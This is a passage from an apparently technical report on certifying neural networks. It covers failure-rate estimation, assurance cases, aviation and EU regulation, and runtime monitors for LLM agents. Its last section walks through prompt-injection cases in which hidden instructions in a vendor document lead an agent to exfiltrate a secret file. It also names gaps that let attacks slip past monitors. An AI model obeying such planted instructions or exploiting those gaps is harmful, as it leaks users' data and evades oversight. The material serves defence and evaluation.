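Suppose 70 percent of bolts are clean, 25 percent oily and 5 percent rusty, and the classifier gets 1, 4 and 20 percent of these groups wrong, respectively. The overall failure rate is 0.7 + 1 + 1 = 2.7 percent. If a new supplier changes the shares to 40, 40 and 20 percent, the manufacturer can work out, without running the classifier again, that the failure rate rises to 6 percent.

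Zhao and colleagues use much smaller cells, for which they need a label and a failure rate:

1. They measure the smallest distance between any two labelled examples of different classes and make the cells smaller than that, so that one label should be right for the whole cell.
2. They estimate each cell's weight from the density of the data around it.
3. They take the cell's label from the examples in it. If it has none, they let the classifier vote on random points from the cell, which assumes that it does better than guessing there.
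4. They classify random points from the cell and count the errors.

They tried this on points in a square, where they could examine all 62,500 cells, and on two image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Data | Error on the test set | Average failure rate of the cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
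| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For the points, weighting raises the failure rate because the errors cluster near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common. The image results are much less reliable. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most common cells. They also gave no measure of uncertainty for these results.

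A verifier can replace the random points in step 4. If it proves that the classifier is right throughout a cell, the failure rate there is zero, whatever the distribution of inputs within the cell. If it proves this for only part of the cell, the assessor can count the rest as failures. Random points provide little evidence of security against an attacker who searches the cell for an error. Against such an attacker, the assessor should set λᵢ to 1 for every cell without a complete proof.

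The weights are hard to estimate because developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class, so their data does not show how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Zhao and colleagues note that the problem is easier because unlabelled data from actual use is enough to estimate the weights. But their confidence calculation treats the estimates for different cells as independent, an assumption they admit is hard to justify.

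### A measured error rate inside a system proof

A single wrong answer may do no harm if the rest of the system corrects it. TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) examined how likely the aircraft was to stray more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. They could not verify the camera and network directly, so they replaced both with measured error rates.

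They first sorted the network's estimates into five positions and three headings, and counted its errors on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then combined these rates with a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. A program called a probabilistic model checker uses this chain to compute the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

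The first two decisions can be calculated by hand. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight. The controller should go straight on, but the measured errors make it do so only 61 percent of the time. It turns right 27 percent of the time, mostly because the network reads the heading as left, and it turns left 12 percent of the time. After turning right by mistake, it has a 3.7 percent chance of turning right again, which in this model takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. The chance of an unsafe heading within two decisions is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 percent. The model checker took less than a tenth of a second for a run of 30 decisions.

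The calculation is exact for the given error rates, but those rates come from a sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the final probability, but could not get beyond four decisions within two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as right. With zero cases in 2,101 images, the true rate could still be up to about 0.14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

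The method also assumes that the images represent the conditions of use and that those conditions stay the same. A follow-up study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 percent of the bright images and 53.87 percent of the dark ones. If the aircraft had at least a 90 percent chance of starting on the centre line and heading straight, the probability of an unsafe state over 40 decisions was at most 3.0 percent in bright light and 55.1 percent in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 30.7 percent, which is about ten times too high in bright light and far too low in the dark. More images of the same mixture would narrow the confidence interval around the pooled figure but would not correct these errors.

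Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for journeys where the order of bright and dark stretches is unknown. Suppose the chance of an unsafe state in each stretch is at most ε, and each stretch leaves the aircraft in a condition where the same bound holds for the next. The chance of an unsafe state over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 1 percent, the chance over ten stretches is at most 9.6 percent, whatever their order.

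### Prior confidence from a proof

Some properties cover the whole operational domain, such as the property that the car in *Vehicle* stays on the road. If a proof of such a property is right and applies to the delivered program, the system never violates the property. An assessor may still doubt the proof and want to test the system too. Bayesian inference combines the proof and the tests by starting with a degree of belief and updating it with the test results. It normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify so many numbers.

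Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the beliefs that the assessor can support, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. Suppose the assessor is willing to put a probability of p on the system never failing. If it isn't perfect, it fails at some unknown rate x. After k tests without a failure, the probability that the next m uses also succeed is at least the smallest value, over all x, of

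(p + (1 − p)(1 − x)^(k + m)) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − x)^k).

The worst x is an intermediate value, because a system that fails often would have failed the tests, and one that almost never fails will probably survive the next m uses. With p = 0.9 and k = m = 1,000, the worst case is a failure rate of about 1 in 1,400. The table gives the guaranteed probability that the next 1,000 uses all succeed.

| Prior confidence that the system never fails | No tests | 1,000 successful tests | 10,000 successful tests |
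|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 48% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

For comparison, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion gets 50 percent after 1,000 successful tests. A credible proof can therefore replace a lot of testing.

A system that has failed even once cannot be perfect. If the assessor's only prior belief was about the system being perfect, a single failure therefore reduces the guaranteed probability to zero (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). To get a useful result, the assessor also needs evidence that the failure rate is probably small even if it isn't zero.

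Salako and Muhammad also calculated how many more tests a cautious assessor needs. With a common prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 successful tests justify a 99 percent probability that the next 46 uses succeed. If the assessor keeps only three of that prior's probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest, the same claim requires 46,861 tests. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a developer repairs the fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count.

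Someone still has to choose p. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) suggest basing prior confidence on the whole development process, including formal verification. They accept that a classifier cannot be perfect where people disagree about the right label, so for such systems the prior would express confidence in a low failure rate instead of a zero one. They describe their link from development work to failure rates as an initial idea. A proof about 800 photographs does not justify a large p for the bolt network, which has already failed on 120 others. The method suits small controllers with proofs covering their whole domain much better than it suits image classifiers.

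### The assurance case

Each of these calculations depends on claims that it does not establish. An assurance case lists those claims with the evidence for each. The framework just described uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each. The diagram also shows the context and assumptions of each claim.

The bolt manufacturer's main claim might be that at least 75 percent of cracked bolts are safe from edited photographs. It rests on the following claims:

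| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The 800 proofs hold for the delivered program | File hashes, proof certificates, replayed counterexamples | A bug in the verifier, rounding, a changed network |
| The 1,000 bolts represent future deliveries | Records of how and when staff picked them | A new supplier, camera or type of bolt |
| The results are independent | One photograph per bolt, from many batches | Batches whose bolts share the same flaw |
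| The manufacturer fixed the rules in advance | A dated test plan | Photographs removed after the test |
| The property describes the harm | Reports of past fraud, review by inspectors | A supplier who cheats in another way |

Software can keep such a case up to date. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VNVSPEC, which links each requirement to its tests and proofs and can export the result as a GSN diagram. Each piece of evidence gets a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. By default, a requirement with any inconclusive evidence and no failures counts as inconclusive, so missing results aren't counted as passes.

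That rule suits requirements that must hold every time. The manufacturer's requirement concerns a rate, so the manufacturer should enter the whole test as one result, with its limits of 0.77 and 0.90, instead of 1,000 separate verdicts. Arief and colleagues tested the tool mainly on itself, with 36 requirements and 449 tests. The tool can show that a claim has no evidence, but when there is evidence, an engineer still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

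### Where the argument breaks

If the sample is even slightly unrepresentative, the network may not meet the 75 percent requirement. Suppose 5 percent of future bolts come from a supplier that was not sampled, so nobody knows how the network handles them. In the worst case none of them is safe, and the lower limit falls from 0.774 to 0.95 × 0.774, or 0.735, which is too low to meet the requirement. An unsampled share of just over 3 percent would be enough. The manufacturer can sample the new supplier's bolts separately or exclude them from the operational domain until it has done so.

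Dependence between results has a similar effect. If the 1,000 bolts came from 100 batches of ten, and all the bolts in a batch behaved alike, the test would give only 100 independent results. With 80 batches proved and 12 broken, the limits would widen to 0.71 and 0.94, and the test would neither confirm the 75 percent requirement nor refute the 92 percent one. The same problem affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to their model of the taxiing system. The safeguard rejects unreliable images and takes another picture, up to ten times. It rejected 17.9 percent of the test images. If the rejections were independent, ten in a row would happen about three times in 100 million, but they probably aren't, because a taxiway that is too dark in one picture will probably still be too dark when the next is taken.

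If assessors doubt that test results are independent, more tests without a failure can lower their confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered assessors who thought there was a 5 percent chance that successes tended to come in runs. As successful tests accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 first rose, then fell towards zero.

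A simplified example shows why. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities:

- The system fails once in 100,000 uses (60 percent likely).
- The system fails once in 1,000 uses (35 percent likely).
- The system fails once in 1,000 uses, but a fault in the test program makes every test pass (5 percent likely).

After 10,000 successful tests, the second possibility is almost ruled out, and confidence in the good system rises to 92 percent. But even the good system would probably fail at least once in a million tests. If all million succeed, the faulty test program is the only plausible explanation left, and confidence in the good system drops to about 0.05 percent.

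*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise warns that testing can become futile when the other evidence is weak. In Salako and Zhao's preliminary results, this problem was much smaller when the assessor already had some confidence that the software contained no faults. A proof could supply that confidence. The tester can also address the problem directly by including photographs that the network is known to get wrong and checking that the test program reports failures.

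Changing the rules after the test can produce a pass from the same data. Suppose the manufacturer removes 40 photographs as too blurred, all of them from the 200 without a proof. The sample then has 800 proofs among 960 photographs, the lower limit rises to 0.81, and the previously undecided 80 percent requirement appears to be met. Choosing the perturbation budget after trying several has the same effect. Lowering the required percentage, by contrast, leaves the limits of 0.77 and 0.90 valid. But the manufacturer presumably asked for 80 percent because of the harm that faulty bolts cause, and a lower requirement does not reduce that harm.

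None of these calculations accounts for doubt about the specification. A supplier might upload a photograph of a different, intact bolt, which would change the image by far more than the 0.03 per pixel that the proofs cover. All 800 proofs would still be correct, but more proofs of the same kind would not cover this attack. Conservative Bayesian inference does not help either, because, as Salako and Muhammad stress, its results are cautious only relative to the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim in question.

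The manufacturer can only look for such gaps by other means, such as asking inspectors how they would cheat the system, comparing the specification with past cases of fraud, and paying someone outside the project to argue against the assurance case. Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe the common practice of restricting a new system's use at first and relaxing the restrictions as confidence grows. For the bolts, inspectors could check a random tenth of the accepted deliveries by hand during the first year. If they found cracked bolts that had got through in ways nobody had specified, the manufacturer could add those ways to the threat model.

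## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

The bolt manufacturer can decide for itself whether its assurance case is good enough, but a company that wants to put a neural network in an aircraft has to convince a regulator. Regulators generally expect a mixture of proofs, tests and documents, and aviation regulators have gone furthest in stating what evidence they want for each claim.

### What EASA asks for

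The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, publishes a concept paper on machine learning that lists objectives for applicants. Each objective comes with an "anticipated means of compliance", the evidence that the agency expects to accept. Issue 02, from March 2024, is guidance and not law. Several of its objectives concern the inference model, which is the converted version of the trained network that runs on board:

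| Objective | What the applicant must show | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-06 | Converting or optimising the network has not damaged its properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods |
| IMP-07 | The effect of any difference between the training and verification computers | Analysis, for example of their mathematical libraries |
| IMP-08 | How well the inference model performs | Results on test data, with any change from the trained network explained |
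| IMP-09 | Outputs stay stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise | Verification cases throughout the operational domain, including its edges |
| IMP-10 | The network copes with adverse conditions | Test cases, such as snow and fog, and some from outside the domain |
| IMP-11 | The component meets its requirements once integrated | Tests on the target hardware and with the real sensors or similar ones |

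A proof alone cannot satisfy this list, because several objectives call for tests. IMP-06 comes closest to requiring a proof, although EASA also mentions running the same test data through both versions and comparing the results. That comparison is weaker evidence than a proof, because quantisation can leave every answer on the test data unchanged and still reduce the margin that protects a cracked bolt's score from the supplier's edits.

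Applicants must also show that their verification is complete. Among other things, EASA wants performance results that cover "all pairs" of the parameters that define the operational domain. In ordinary software testing, this means trying every combination of values for each pair of parameters. Suppose a runway camera must handle four values each of weather, light, surface, speed and mounting angle. There are 1,024 possible combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of values. A network that fails only when fog, dusk and a wet surface coincide could therefore pass.

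The disturbances in IMP-09 are accidental. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, an earlier white paper from French industry by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), excluded cybersecurity. A buyer concerned about attacks should therefore prefer a proof of stability to tests with random sensor noise.

### The EASA–Collins report on formal methods

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how far proofs could meet these objectives in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), published in April 2023. They tried the methods on the estimator of bearing life whose properties Collins also gave to the verification competition. The agency's summary, EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, and a talk by Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe how the project matched methods to objectives:

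| What the applicant must show | Method |
|---|---|
| The data is of good quality | Statistical methods |
| The network is stable and robust | Formal methods, supported by statistics |
| The network behaves as intended | Formal proof of properties such as monotonicity |

EASA concluded that formal methods can be used to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. The estimator only informs maintenance on the ground, so the project does not show that EASA would accept the same evidence for a network that steers an aircraft. Collins also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cofer, who works there, listed "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" as one of the project's goals.

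His talk explains why the usual evidence for aviation software does not work for neural networks. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests run, because untested code may do something unintended. The bolt classifier runs all its multiplications on every photograph, so full coverage reveals almost nothing about it. Engineers also normally trace each line of code back to a requirement, but no individual weight corresponds to one.

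Cofer suggested starting with networks whose failure would matter little, or whose inputs are simple. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. He thought an applicant at level D could test the network as a black box against its requirements, perhaps adding a description of its data and operational domain. A network with a few numerical inputs might qualify even at level A if the applicant could use formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing to rule out unintended behaviour. He did not think complex networks, such as those that process images, could meet the objectives yet.

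One of his examples shows what a proof can add. He and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The designers had not intended this.

Progress since then has been modest. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional certification up to level C for selected applications, such as reading runway signs. They consider standard methods insufficient above that level.

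### Checking every entry in a table

Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem of scale for one type of system. Collision-avoidance systems can look up their advice in a huge table, and a neural network can compress the table but makes some mistakes. A safety net stores those mistakes separately:

1. Run the network on every entry in the table.
2. Store each entry for which the network gives the wrong advice.
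3. In flight, check the stored entries first, and use the network only if the current situation is not among them.

If a table has a million entries and the network reproduces 97 percent of them, the safety net stores the other 30,000, so the combined system agrees with the whole table. In tests on simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems, Christensen and colleagues found networks that reproduced at least 97 percent of the data. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the horizontal table and more than ten times smaller than the vertical one.

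This exhaustive testing works as a proof because the list of inputs is finite. Real distances and angles fall between the table's entries, so the guarantee holds in flight only if the system first rounds each measurement to an entry. Earlier researchers, working with only one pair of aircraft speeds, divided the inputs of a similar system into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network's advice throughout each box, which also covers the values between entries. Both methods treat the table as the specification, so they would reproduce any bad advice in it.

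### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act (EASA, 2026). The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a human present. It accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

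The conference paper contains no pass marks. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. It applies the same principle to AI-based tools used by aviation companies, so a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. The principle would also suit neural-network verifiers, since a company that checks each proof certificate with a separate program relies less on the verifier.

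Industry is writing a companion standard, which SAE International numbers ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE numbers ED-324. In Cofer's outline of an earlier draft, developers define the operational domain and data, train the network, and verify it for three things:

- Generalisation: it handles inputs that lie between its training examples.
- Stability: small disturbances do not cause large changes in its output.
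- Robustness: it copes with inputs near the boundary of its operational domain.

They then implement the network by conventional methods and show that it still has these properties on the target hardware. "Robustness" here has little to do with attackers. "Stability" is closer to what security researchers call local robustness, so a buyer should check which definition a certificate uses.

The standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, and EUROCAE opened a draft for comment that month. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until the committee publishes it, suppliers can follow the draft but cannot claim compliance with a finished standard.

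### ISO standards for neural networks and cars

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, so a proof is the kind of evidence it calls for. The user has to define the set of inputs to which a property applies and choose a method suited to the network. The standard does not specify how large the set should be or what share of inputs needs a proof. The bolt manufacturer could use it to organise its verification, but not to decide whether a budget of 0.03 per pixel is enough.

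ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera blinded by the sun. Carmakers handle deliberate attacks mainly under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. According to Arief and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceable evidence supported by an argument, so an engineer has to link each hazard to a requirement, a metric and a result, usually in an assurance case.

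A proof can be one of the results linked to a hazard, but the link does not make it relevant. Suppose a carmaker links the hazard "the car hits a pedestrian" to a proof that its detector withstands a camera movement of 0.01 millimetres. The record is complete, but the proof hardly reduces the risk. An assessor has to judge whether the set of perturbations the proof covers matches the hazard.

### The EU AI Act

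Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life cycle. Providers must

- state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in its instructions
- make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup systems
- take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

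The article names these attacks but does not specify an attacker's budget or knowledge, so each provider has to write its own threat model. It contains no numbers, and it neither requires nor excludes formal proofs. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Certified accuracy with a confidence bound fits this description well. Annex IV also requires technical documentation, so a proof alone does not satisfy the Act. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself.

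Harmonised standards are meant to make these duties more precise. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the most important standards by the end of 2026. A standard for uses as different as marking exams and assessing credit will probably explain how to choose and measure a threshold instead of setting one number for every use.

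The EU has also postponed the duties themselves. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Act reaches aircraft and cars mainly through the rules for their own industries, which is why EASA is writing its own rules.

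### NIST's voluntary guidance

In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks provides a vocabulary for threat models and treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones. It also reviews defences and their limits. For evasion attacks, it covers adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, and warns that formal verification takes a lot of computation and scales poorly. A supplier can use it to show which attacks it has considered, but the taxonomy contains no pass-or-fail test.

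NIST is still developing its guidance on testing. In July 2025 it released an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, as part of a project that prepares early drafts for standards bodies to develop further. In January 2026 it released draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. Neither document sets a numerical threshold that a regulator could enforce. A contract can still make the guidance binding, for example by requiring a supplier to test its product against every applicable attack in the taxonomy.

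### How the demands compare

| Text | Threat model required | Numerical threshold | Formal proof accepted | Duties after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Expected disturbances and adverse conditions; security also needs evidence | None for all systems | Yes, alongside tests | Monitoring of performance, changed data, incidents and cyber threats |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Disturbances and the edges of the domain | Performance target for each system | Researchers have mapped proofs to its objectives | None in the 2023 outline |
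| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A defined set of inputs, but no attacker | None | Yes, its main subject | Describes uses of formal methods during operation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Hazards; attacks mainly under another standard | Set for each system | Yes, as part of a safety argument | Monitoring and reassessment |
| EU AI Act | Names attacks but sets no budget | Chosen in advance by the provider | Neither required nor excluded | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |
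| NIST guidance | Provides vocabulary | None | Discussed among the defences | Recommended, not required |

### Should regulators fix the thresholds?

None of these texts sets a minimum robust accuracy for every system. Supporters of fixed thresholds argue that nobody can enforce a requirement without a number. Arief and colleagues built a program that flags vague phrases in requirements, including "as appropriate". Article 15's "appropriate level" has the same weakness. If the law leaves the number open, a supplier can choose one that its product already meets, and a small buyer may lack the expertise or bargaining power to demand more. A common threshold would also let buyers compare products.

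Opponents reply that suppliers would try to meet the error limit rather than improve security, which they can do without changing the network. Suppose a regulator allows a 2 percent error rate. The bolt classifier has an overall error rate of 2.7 percent and does worst on rusty bolts, so it would fail. If the supplier excludes rusty bolts from the operational domain, the rate falls to 1.8 percent and the product passes. The exclusion is legitimate if the factory then inspects rusty bolts by hand, but misleading if they still go through the classifier.

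Tests of robust accuracy offer similar opportunities. MeanSparse's apparent gain disappeared under a stronger attack, but a gain like that would get a borderline product past a threshold based on the standard attack. Such a threshold also becomes outdated as attacks improve, and a supplier that has passed has little reason to keep improving its product.

A requirement with a precise number can also be a bad one. In one example, Arief and colleagues require an input gate to reject every image in a blurred test set. A gate that rejects all images, blurred or not, would pass. They also require the gate to reject images whose blur measure, the "variance of Laplacian", exceeds 0.35. That quantity normally falls as an image gets blurrier, so a gate built as written would reject the sharp images.

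Aviation has long had a strict threshold for whole systems. Under EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can confirm such a rate by testing software, so regulators also examine how a company developed it. The threshold still helps engineers decide how much redundancy the aircraft needs and how carefully to develop each part.

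A single threshold for all machine learning would be a mistake, because the harms and the attackers differ too much. McDaniel and colleagues doubted that researchers would agree on a universal attacker, and the participants who proposed a "building code" for AI in 2019 did not write its rules. Fixed thresholds make more sense for a single application, where a regulator can also fix the operational domain, the perturbation set and the confidence level. Independent testers should choose the attacks and keep the test data secret, because suppliers can't easily tune a product to a test they haven't seen.

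## Specifying and verifying language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a program that lets a language model call tools, such as an email account or a payment system. Suppose the bolt manufacturer uses an agent to read suppliers' emails, answer their questions and pay their invoices. The methods used to verify the bolt classifier do not work for this agent.

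The classifier's perturbation set is a box around a photograph, and a verifier can calculate with the whole box because pixel brightness is a number. Text has no comparable box, since a small edit such as changing "pay" to "don't pay" can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. A verifier could allow small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the network, but almost all points in the resulting box correspond to no text. Trying every input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs of 1,000 tokens, and many inputs are longer.

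The outputs are just as hard to specify. Unlike "the score stays above zero", "the answer is harmless" is not a formula, and the same advice about which acid dissolves a bolt could help a mechanic or a burglar. *Science of Safe AI* lists this among the limits of formal verification, which often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning.

Size is the third obstacle. Verifiers already struggle with the verification competition's vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that researchers often use to test agents, has 70 billion parameters, roughly 900,000 times as many.

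Engineers can still get guarantees if they specify a narrower property than "every answer is harmless." The strongest guarantees are about an agent's actions, because a short program can check a tool call's name and arguments.

### Rules for actions

An email with hidden instructions does the manufacturer little harm until the agent acts on it, for example by paying a criminal. The manufacturer can therefore place a program between the agent and the payment system that checks every call before it takes effect. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a language for such checks. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. A rule for the manufacturer might be:

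```
rule @check_payee
trigger Transfer
check !is_known_supplier
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the agent tries to pay anyone who is not a known supplier, the program pauses and prompts a person to confirm. In tests by Wang and colleagues, rules like this one stopped more than 90 percent of unsafe runs by agents that write and execute code, and added only milliseconds of delay.

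A criminal can get around the payee rule by writing in a real supplier's name that its account number has changed. To catch this, the program must know where the account number came from. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps track of such origins. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. One language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program.
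2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an account number.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

Hidden instructions cannot add a step to the plan, but they can change a value. One of CaMeL's policies blocks a password change unless the new password comes from a trusted source. The manufacturer could likewise block any payment to an account number that the second model extracted from an email.

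### Tracing one rule through one email

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, do without a fixed plan. Their monitor, FORGE, records which events may have influenced which others and checks each action against rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. One of the rules is

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
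```

It blocks any action that sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted ("tainted") input and sensitive data. Further rules label any event that depends on a tainted event as tainted, and do the same for secrets.

In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary:

1. The agent opens the document, which contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. FORGE has a record that this text is untrusted.
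2. The agent obeys the instruction and opens an internal file, which FORGE records as sensitive.
3. The agent calls the email tool with the outside address. FORGE suspends the call.
4. FORGE follows the recorded dependencies back from the call and finds both the document and the file. All three conditions hold, so it blocks the email and tells the agent why.

If the agent had opened only the vendor's document, the action would not depend on a secret, and this rule would allow the summary.

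Palumbo and colleagues tried a similar attack five times on an agent instructed in its prompt not to leak data, and it leaked a top-secret file every time. With FORGE, it never did. Five trials are weak evidence, but if FORGE intercepts every relevant action, records the facts correctly and has the right policy, no forbidden action can take place, whatever the language model does.

Each of those conditions can fail. For instance, FORGE does not intercept network traffic that bypasses the software libraries it monitors. In a larger test, the few attacks that still succeeded worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rules can express. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a monitor that accepts facts only from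 tool results and users' messages, never from the model's claims, so an agent cannot satisfy the monitor's rules by claiming that the user has already confirmed a payment.

Nikolaou and colleagues check some rules even earlier, before the plan runs. Their program turns CaMeL's plan into a diagram of every order in which its steps could run, then searches the diagram for violations. It can enforce a requirement such as "every ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". Checking each call separately can't enforce this requirement, because no single call breaks it. They could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies this way. Most of the other six depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file.

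### The cost in completed tasks

A test of rules has to count completed tasks as well as successful attacks, because an agent that does nothing never follows an attacker's instructions. The table gives results on two benchmarks. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, messaging and office work. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks, such as shopping, in which the agent must adapt to what it finds. *AgentDyn* (2026) also reports results for DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can approve departures from it. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

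| Rules | Benchmark | Tasks completed without the rules | Tasks completed with them | Successful attacks without | Successful attacks with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, strict data-flow policy | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 33.2% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, policy on each action's origins | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 62.5% | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 53.3% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn | 53.3% | 30.0% | 37.8% | 0.8% |

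All four rows use GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The stricter of the two FORGE policies forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The second checks whether the user requested the action and where its arguments came from. Replacing the strict policy with the second nearly doubled the number of completed tasks and left the rate of successful attacks below 1 percent.

CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the four language models in the main comparison. It fixes its plan before it reads anything, but every AgentDyn task is designed to depend on instructions that the agent finds along the way, such as a request to enter a code sent by email. The result is therefore a worst case for CaMeL. Its performance on AgentDojo is less clear. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on that benchmark as comparable to that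 of an undefended agent. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on it, none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The adaptation may account for some of the loss. A buyer should measure the loss on its own tasks with its own model.

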